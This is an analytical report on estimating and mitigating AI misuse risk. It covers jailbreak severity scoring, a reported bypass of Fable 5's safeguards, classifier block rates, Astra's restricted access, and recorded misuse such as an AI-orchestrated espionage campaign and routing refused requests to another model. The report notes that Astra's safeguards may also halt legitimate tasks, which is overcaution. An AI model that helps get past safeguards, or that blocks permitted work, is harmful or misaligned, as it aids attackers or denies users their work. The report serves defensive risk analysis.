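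In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the researchers' demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If so, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing new. However, this is the developer's own account, and it covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

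Anthropic has since built the idea into a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily he can turn it into an attack, and how easily he can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest overall rating whatever the other three are. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would rate higher if no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

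### Published figures

No developer appears to have published a full case with the numbers that the uplift model needs. Anthropic has published part of one for Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, internal and outside teams tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company aimed to make such jailbreaks "very expensive to produce", but the statement doesn't give the cost or estimate how many attackers would pay it.

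After the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This doesn't mean uplift falls by 99%. If one try in 100 got through, each try took a minute and nothing else stopped the attacker, he would need 100 minutes on average. If he lost his account after ten tries, he would have about a 10% chance of success per account, and most of his cost would come from replacing accounts. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

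*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a study by outside researchers, estimates the total harm from cybercrime that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add under different release conditions. If only trusted customers could use the model, the added harm would stay below a reference level of $1 billion a year, reaching $0.63 billion if existing cybercrime costs $1 trillion. The estimate depends on multipliers for how much each release condition exposes the model to attackers, and the study cites no evidence for them. Multipliers about 60% higher would raise the $0.63 billion to the reference level. The study presents the figure as one for auditors to check, and a measured curve of the time needed to get past the safeguards would be a good starting point.

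## Using the results to choose mitigations

A safeguard that removes 90% of a model's uplift can still be a poor choice if a cheaper measure outside the model would prevent more harm. Analysts can compare the two by ranking measures on

(*expected harm before* − *expected harm after attackers adapt*) / *cost*

Both the price of a measure and the time it takes from honest users should count against it. The formula does not include how alarming a capability looks.

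Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year on the members of a trade association, each for $50,000. Forged requests succeed 2% of the time, and requests from stolen mailboxes succeed 1.5% of the time. Fraudsters use the route that succeeds more often, so they send forged requests and take 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1 million a year. The association considers a filter that halves the success rate of forged requests, mailbox security that cuts the success rate of the other route to 0.5%, and a compulsory phone call before any payment to a new account, which cuts both success rates by 40%.

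| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm removed if fraudsters don't adapt | Harm removed after they adapt | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $100,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $2.50 |
| Mailbox security | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Filter and mailbox security | $150,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $3.33 |
| Phone call | $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $4.00 |

The filter looks better than the phone call until fraudsters switch to mailboxes. Mailbox security prevents nothing on its own but doubles the filter's effect, so analysts need to score combinations of measures as well as individual ones. The scores also change after each purchase. Once the phone call is in place, adding the filter and mailbox security removes another $300,000 for $150,000, or $2 for each dollar spent.

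If fraud using a clone of the chief executive's voice succeeded only 0.5% of the time, no fraudster would choose it, and blocking it would prevent no losses until the other routes became harder. This would be true even though a demonstration of the cloned voice might frighten the members more than any email.

The ratio can rank a mitigation first even if it removes little of the harm. A $1,000 poster that prevented one fraud every five years would remove $10 of harm per dollar spent, the best score of all, but leave 99% of the harm. A company with a limit on risk should therefore look for the cheapest combination that gets below the limit. The result also depends on whose harm the analyst counts. If the fraudsters move on to companies outside the association, its members are safer but total losses may not fall. An AI developer has the same problem when its safeguards drive attackers to another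 company's model.

### Where to put the barrier

A step that many pathways share is a good place for a barrier because attackers can't avoid it by switching between those pathways. Both routes in the trade association's example end with a payment to an account the fraudster controls, so the phone call works against either one.

Minimal cut sets list the defender's failures instead of the attacker's steps, so they draw attention to what to fix. In the earlier fault tree, correcting the phone list removes only one of the two cut sets. Making the bank act faster removes both, although it doesn't stop fraudsters from trying.

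A bottleneck already stops most attempts, so the priority is to preserve it. With AI-written emails, our invoice fraudster succeeded 2% of the time because nine out of ten clerks who believed him still phoned the chief executive. Suppose a new model lets him deceive half of the clerks who phone. Then 55% of the clerks who believe the email will pay, and his success rate rises to 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 11%. If the company can't make the call reliable again, it needs an equally strong barrier elsewhere. To bring the rate back to 2%, the bank would have to let only 9% of the payments through, instead of 50%.

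Replacing a bottleneck that AI has removed makes sense when restoring it would cost more than adding a new barrier, or when nobody can restore it. A developer can block its model from helping with a difficult step, but this preserves the bottleneck only while attackers have no other model that will help. The new barrier should preferably be at a step where AI gives little help, or the next model may remove it too.

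### Defensive lessons from two cyber studies

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind present their results for defenders as a table of attack types and phases, shaded to show how much AI might reduce the attacker's cost. They recommend looking for phases where AI helps attackers and existing defences are thin. The model they tested did best at avoiding detection, which matters mainly after a break-in, when the attacker installs software and communicates with it. They advise paying more attention to evasion and persistence.

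Their cost survey seems to suggest a different priority, since installation and command and control made up only 9.6% of the average attack's cost, compared with 35.9% for weaponisation. The two results are compatible because many attacks can fail at staying hidden even if it costs little to attempt. Defenders therefore need success rates as well as costs. The survey also found that bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in major data breaches than in other attacks, which favours several layers of defence over one strong one.

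The map's shading is out of date because it is based on an old model, the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the team planned to keep updating it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt when AI changes their costs, but the map doesn't show where they would go. Two other uses of the method may last longer. Security teams can imitate a known group of attackers and add AI at the phases where it saves the most. They can also compare defences by the cost each imposes on an attacker with AI. For example, if two defences each cost a human attacker $20,000 to get past, but AI cuts that to $2,000 for the first and $15,000 for the second (invented figures), the second is now much better value.

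The priorities from SaferAI's models are less settled. Murray and colleagues' detailed results show large contributions from lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), as well as from the three steps mentioned earlier (initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage). Even initial access, one of the largest contributors in many scenarios, made a negative contribution in others. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact values for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first.

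Even a correct list of this kind isn't enough to decide where to defend. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's chance of getting in from 20% to 40%, while the chance of locking the files afterwards stays at 50%. All the uplift is in the first step, but halving the attacker's chance of success at either step cuts the overall chance from 20% to 10%, so the company should choose the cheaper defence. If the costs are similar, defending the second step may be better because AI hasn't yet helped with it.

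SaferAI's models leave out defenders' reactions and AI safeguards. They can therefore be used to estimate harm before a mitigation is introduced, but would need to be extended to estimate harm afterwards.

### Inside the model and outside it

In its 2026 guidance on cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that most obstruct attackers and focus on stopping the model from helping with those. It lists measures for developers and for the wider world but doesn't recommend a particular combination. It also notes that many still need research to confirm that they work. The table adds measures from payments and biology.

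| Measure | What it acts on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training and refusals | Requests to the model | Users can train refusals out of an open-weight copy |
| Monitoring | Suspicious use over time | Flags some honest users; human review is slow |
| Vetted access | Who can use the dangerous abilities | Small organisations may fail the checks |
| Patching software | A flaw, whoever tries to exploit it | Protects only those who install the patch |
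| Payment checks | The step where fraudsters collect | Slows honest payments |
| DNA synthesis screening | The step from a digital design to physical material | Sellers and makers of equipment must take part |
| Public health | The damage after an outbreak starts | Doesn't prevent the attack |

Safeguards inside the model can remove only the harm that the model adds, while measures outside it, such as patching, also reduce harm from attackers who don't use it. In the invented ransomware case from the section on expected harm, gangs caused $2.0 million of damage a year without AI and $6.9 million with it. A safeguard that removed 90% of the uplift would prevent 0.9 × $4.9 million ≈ $4.4 million a year. Patching that halved the attacks' chance of success would prevent half of the $6.9 million, or about $3.5 million. The safeguard therefore prevents more damage, unless many of the gangs can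 get the same help from another model. If 60% of them can, the safeguard prevents only $1.8 million, about half as much as patching.

For biology, Chan and colleagues consider access control the most consequential safeguard on a model, because a developer can monitor and revoke access only while it controls the model. They call DNA synthesis a critical control point, since a design can't do harm until it is made into a physical molecule. They also argue that preventing misuse of specialised biological models depends mostly on controls outside the model. These models process sequences rather than conversations, so they can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request as a chatbot can.

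No published estimate appears to rank all these measures by effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes closest, but it covered model safeguards and synthesis screening together, so the fall in estimated risk can't be divided between them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and as a system, which would fill part of this gap. Two filters that each stop 90% of harmful requests stop 99% together if their failures are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same requests.

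### Astra: from a test result to restricted access

A developer can introduce mitigations before it reaches a final decision on a model's capability level, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights among the controls OpenAI had begun to introduce. Acting early makes sense because a company can lift a temporary restriction but can't recover stolen weights.

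On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of developing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits.

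OpenAI then described two pathways to severe harm: misuse by an attacker and unauthorised action by the model. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, monitored for abuse across conversations, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first and expand access for defenders later. In effect, OpenAI restricted the abilities most useful to an attacker and left most other uses open.

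Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged this but did not estimate how often it would happen.

The announcement gives strong evidence on capability and some on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI didn't say how long a skilled attacker would need to get useful help, which Clymer and colleagues' uplift model requires. Nor did it estimate how many attackers might try, what an attack would cost them with and without Astra, or how much harm would remain. It compared Astra with its own previous model, which doesn't show what attackers could do with models from other developers. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe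 harm, and promised more detail in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. From the announcement alone, an outsider can't check that judgement or compare restricted access with alternatives such as a longer delay while defenders patched their software.

### Opus 5.5: one threshold reached, another not

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones. Anthropic had treated the previous model, Opus 5, the same way. A CB-1 finding determines which safeguards a model gets. For example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same generation as Opus 5.5, with the chemical and biological protections it had developed for Opus 5.

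The CB-2 finding is harder to support because it requires evidence that a model can't do something. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's decision to place another of its models below CB-2, but finds the public evidence thin. Anthropic relied mainly on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If ten independent experts all found a model inadequate, up to 26% of such experts could still find it adequate, at 95% confidence. With three experts, the upper limit is 63%.

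The review also criticises one automated test for giving the model too few resources. It estimates that human participants had two to ten times as many, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Its strongest objection is that no third party assessed the model's chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic had let third parties examine it for other risks.

Some of the missing evidence may be impossible to get. Steph Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. The article also reports that Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. This broad restriction also affects honest biologists, but it is easier to justify when a developer can't tell exactly which requests are dangerous.

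A finding of "CB-1 but not CB-2" doesn't include the number of likely attackers, their chance of success or the harm that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's separate risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, go beyond the capability tests in its system cards. Anthropic has released a redacted version of the August 2026 report. Redaction is reasonable where details would help an attacker, but it makes an outside assessor with full access more valuable.

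### What the EU code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to model risks. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

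For each such risk, a signatory must write scenarios, use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how the harm could come about, and take its model evaluations and other evidence into account. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm and compare the result with the criteria for acceptable risk it set in advance. The estimate may be quantitative or qualitative, so a company can comply with a justified rating such as "moderate" and doesn't have to calculate an expected loss in dollars or deaths. Signatories report their analysis to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, so a gap in a public announcement doesn't prove that the company skipped the work.

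### What to measure next

When the evidence is incomplete, an analyst can use *sensitivity analysis* to find which gaps matter, by varying the inputs to an estimate and checking how the result changes. Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that would cost $3 million a year, mostly in lost time for honest users, and would remove 80% of the harm its AI model adds. The central estimates are 500 attacks a year, an extra one percentage point of success from the model, and $1 million of damage per success. The added harm is $5 million a year, of which the safeguard would remove $4 million. That is more than it costs, so it is worth having. These figures and the ranges in the table are invented.

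| Input | Range | Harm removed by the safeguard | Could the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 400 to 600 | $3.2 million to $4.8 million | No |
| Extra chance of success | 0.5 to 1.5 points | $2.0 million to $6.0 million | Yes |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million to $1.2 million | $3.2 million to $4.8 million | No |

The next evaluation should measure how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, for instance in an uplift trial. A better count of attackers probably wouldn't change the decision.

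The developer can also estimate what the trial is worth. Suppose the extra chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 points. Without a trial, the developer adds the safeguard and gains $1 million a year on average. With a perfectly accurate trial, it would add the safeguard only if the figure were 1.5 points. The net gain would then be $3 million a year, so the average across both cases would be $1.5 million. The trial is therefore worth up to $500,000 for each year that its result stays valid. New models may shorten that time considerably.

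An input can be worth reducing even if it isn't worth measuring more precisely. In this example, the estimate of damage per success has a fairly narrow range, so studying it further would add little. But if better backups could halve that damage cheaply, they would halve the harm from every attack, including those that don't use AI.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of several inputs changing together. If both the number of attacks and the damage were at the bottom of their ranges, the safeguard would remove only $2.6 million of harm and would no longer be worth its cost. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the full distribution of simulated harm with the distribution they get when one factor is fixed. The more the distribution changes, the more that factor contributes to the uncertainty. No single factor dominated the uncertainty, so no single new benchmark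 would settle how large the risk is in SaferAI's scenarios.

Where several uncertainties matter, it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to reduce. For the CB-2 threshold, this could mean rerunning the automated test with larger budgets, as the review of Mythos 5.1 recommends, to see whether the score keeps rising. If it does, the original result understated the model's ability, and the developer has a reason to tighten access before recruiting a larger panel of experts.

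## Checking threat models against recorded misuse

Better measurements improve a threat model only if it contains the right attackers and pathways. Analysts can check this against records of real misuse, which show what kinds of attacker use AI and for which steps. Records covering several years may also show whether attacks are becoming more frequent or more successful, and whether the predicted bottlenecks still stop attackers.

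A record can be evidence of use, uplift or harm, and people often mistake one for another. If the police find our invoice fraudster's chatbot history, they know that he used AI, and if a company has lost $50,000 to him, they know that he did harm. To establish uplift, they would also need to know how well he would have done using his old templates instead of AI.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

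Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match to the ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample isn't random. The sample produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% used AI to develop tools, mainly malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 attackers (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading to more machines). This fits earlier predictions fairly well. Weaponisation was the most common bottleneck in Google DeepMind's cost survey, and the same team had concluded from its incident data that evaluators often overlooked evasion. These figures show where attackers want help, but they don't measure how much time or money it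 saves them.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. Accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Other work inside a victim's network, such as collecting passwords, was also much more common among the highest-risk attackers. Technical skill and the number of techniques were weak predictors. Part of this result probably comes from the scoring method, since attackers already inside a network tend to get more points for impact. The score also doesn't measure how much damage anyone did.

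The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of medium-or-higher accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. If the true mix of attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a large change for six months, though not an impossible one. The sample can't show whether the total number of attackers grew, because the researchers chose which accounts to include.

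### GTG-1002

The attacker with the highest score was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes as Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic detected the group's operation in mid-September 2025. AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to the summary in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

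GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. It differed from them because an AI agent linked the steps together and decided what to do next. ATT&CK has no category for this, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous. Anthropic and MITRE are discussing how to extend ATT&CK.

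The campaign is clear evidence of use. It is also evidence of harm, because the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The evidence of uplift is indirect. If the 80% to 90% figure refers to labour, and labour was all that limited the group, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The real increase is probably smaller, because people still have to choose targets and use what they steal. A state-sponsored group might also have carried out this operation without AI.

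SaferAI's simulated experts thought that the AI tools of October 2025 could mislead top state agencies or slow them down, which helped push expected harm from espionage below the baseline. That estimate is worth re-examining, because GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, had already chosen to delegate most of its tactical work to AI. Still, one campaign can't refute an estimate of average harm, and GTG-1002 may not belong at the OC5 level that SaferAI modelled.

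### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers include suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't show what typical misuse looks like. The report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Anthropic's investigators could observe what attackers did with AI, but not what the same attackers would have done without it.

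Several cases involved serious harm. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and demanded a ransom. In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The speed suggests uplift, but to measure it, an analyst would need to know how long similar intrusions take without AI.

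One fraud case gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the labour AI saved. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. If a paid worker could write 1,000 messages a day (an invented figure), the studio would have needed about 170 writers to send as many. It still had to pay real people to make live video calls, which the personas couldn't do.

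Other cases contradict common assumptions about cost and access. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. A threat model based on market prices for AI would overstate his costs, and an identity check on the account would identify the key's owner instead of him.

In the biological cases, people used the models but gained limited uplift at most. In one case, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. It doesn't interpret the cases as evidence that its models have worsened imminent biological threats. The users were mostly researchers with links to state institutions, whereas many capability thresholds concern novices. One platform for such researchers sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, which is a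 real case of attackers switching models.

### Boko Haram's use of AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, studied AI use by the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she describes interviewing 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her they had used major AI systems since 2023 for help with weapons, tactics, security and studying failed attacks. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* puts the total at 57 face-to-face interviews. Juelich says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that both groups had units that specialised in AI and trained others to use it.

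The study is strong evidence that the groups used AI, because members described an organised practice rather than a few experiments. The evidence of uplift is their opinion. One former commander said that AI gave them accuracy where trial and error could kill them. He may well be right, but nobody compared units with and without AI. Former members also can't describe what the groups have done since they left.

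Both groups do great harm, but how much of it is due to AI is unknown. ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they caused 384 deaths, according to the Global Terrorism Index figures in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The interviewees said the use of AI began in 2023, so the rise in 2025 must have had other causes too, unless AI suddenly became much more useful. The attack counts also don't show how often the attacks succeeded.

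The study weakens the conclusion of Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that there is little evidence of AI significantly improving terrorists' operations. But it supports the article's other argument, that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, since a public chatbot has all three qualities.

Juelich says the cases haven't been as severe as the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The recorded cases support giving conventional threats more attention, but they don't show that the two deserve equal effort, because a rare biological attack could kill far more people. Anthropic has already extended its list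 of threats after finding users who developed software for conventional weapons.

### What the records leave out

A developer can study only the misuse it detects among its own users. Victims may keep quiet, or never learn that the attacker used AI. Failed attempts often leave no trace outside the developer's logs, which makes success rates hard to estimate from public records. If the police know of 20 successful AI-assisted frauds, the success rate could be 2% (out of 1,000 attempts) or 0.2% (out of 10,000). The developer often doesn't know whether an attempt succeeded, so matching its records with those of victims would fill part of this gap.

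Nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI, so the baseline has to come from similar attackers, earlier years or a trial. AI can also change what gets recorded. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes the risk that AI improves plotters' technical skill from the risk that it makes them harder to detect. A fall in the number of plots police discover could mean that there were fewer plots or that more went undetected.

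It helps to compare sources that miss different kinds of attackers. Researchers from three British universities analysed more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that a lack of technical skill limited what criminals achieved with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*. This finding and Anthropic's cases can both be true, because Anthropic selected its most notable attackers, while forums attract many ordinary criminals and few intelligence agencies.

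### What zero attacks can establish

There has been no major biological or chemical incident so far, according to Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a recent study of AI-enabled terrorism (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). People sometimes take this as evidence that the risk is negligible.

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper 95% bound, and for large *n* it is approximately

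*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 serious attempts had all failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 1%, or below about 10% if there had been only 30 attempts. Nobody knows the real number of attempts, and failures with 2023 models are weak evidence of how an attempt with today's models would go.

Analysts could count years instead. Chatbots have been widely available for about four years, and for so few trials the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the yearly risk. Four years without such an attack can therefore rule out only very high risks. At an expected average of two attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would have been about one in 3,000. But at a constant yearly risk of 1.05%, Righetti's estimate for an epidemic when AI helps with laboratory work and planning, that chance would have been 96%. It would take about 285 years without an attack to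 lower the upper bound to 1.05%.

Terrorists rarely managed attacks with weapons of mass destruction before AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes their experiments with these weapons after 2001 as crude and of low lethality. A period without such attacks was therefore likely whether or not AI had started to help terrorists.

### How a threat model could be proved wrong

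Analysts need to record a threat model's predictions before the outcomes are known, because an explanation written afterwards can be made to fit any outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts, superforecasters and the public about harmful AI events and financial losses from cybercrime. Such forecasts are easiest to score if they specify the data source, the period and a range.

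Suppose a threat model predicts that AI will raise reported losses from business email compromise from $3 billion to between $3.9 billion and $5.1 billion within a year (the increase is invented). If the reported total is $3.2 billion, the prediction has failed, unless the share of losses that victims report has fallen by at least 18%. The analyst should say in advance how to check for such a fall, so that under-reporting can't be used to excuse any shortfall.

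Loss data can also show whether a bottleneck still holds. In the first section's example, AI-written emails doubled the fraudster's chance of success, from 1% to 2% at ordinary companies and from 0.1% to 0.2% at those with a compulsory phone call, so losses should double at both. If AI also let him deceive one in ten of the clerks who phone, his chance of success would be 3.8% at ordinary companies and 2.2% at the others, and losses would rise about fourfold and 22-fold respectively. A much faster rise at the companies with the compulsory call would suggest that the call no longer works, even if most of the reported cases did not involve AI.

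For rarer attacks, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled act of cyber, biological or chemical terrorism may happen. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper, Kamachee, Juelich and their colleagues published the paper through Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026.

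Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction. Someone should rate the leading models' safeguards now, because after an attack using a closed model, people might call its safeguards poor just because they failed.

Nobody can test predictions about how the first attack will happen until there is one, and they don't show how likely an attack is. Casper also forecast that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which people can check sooner.
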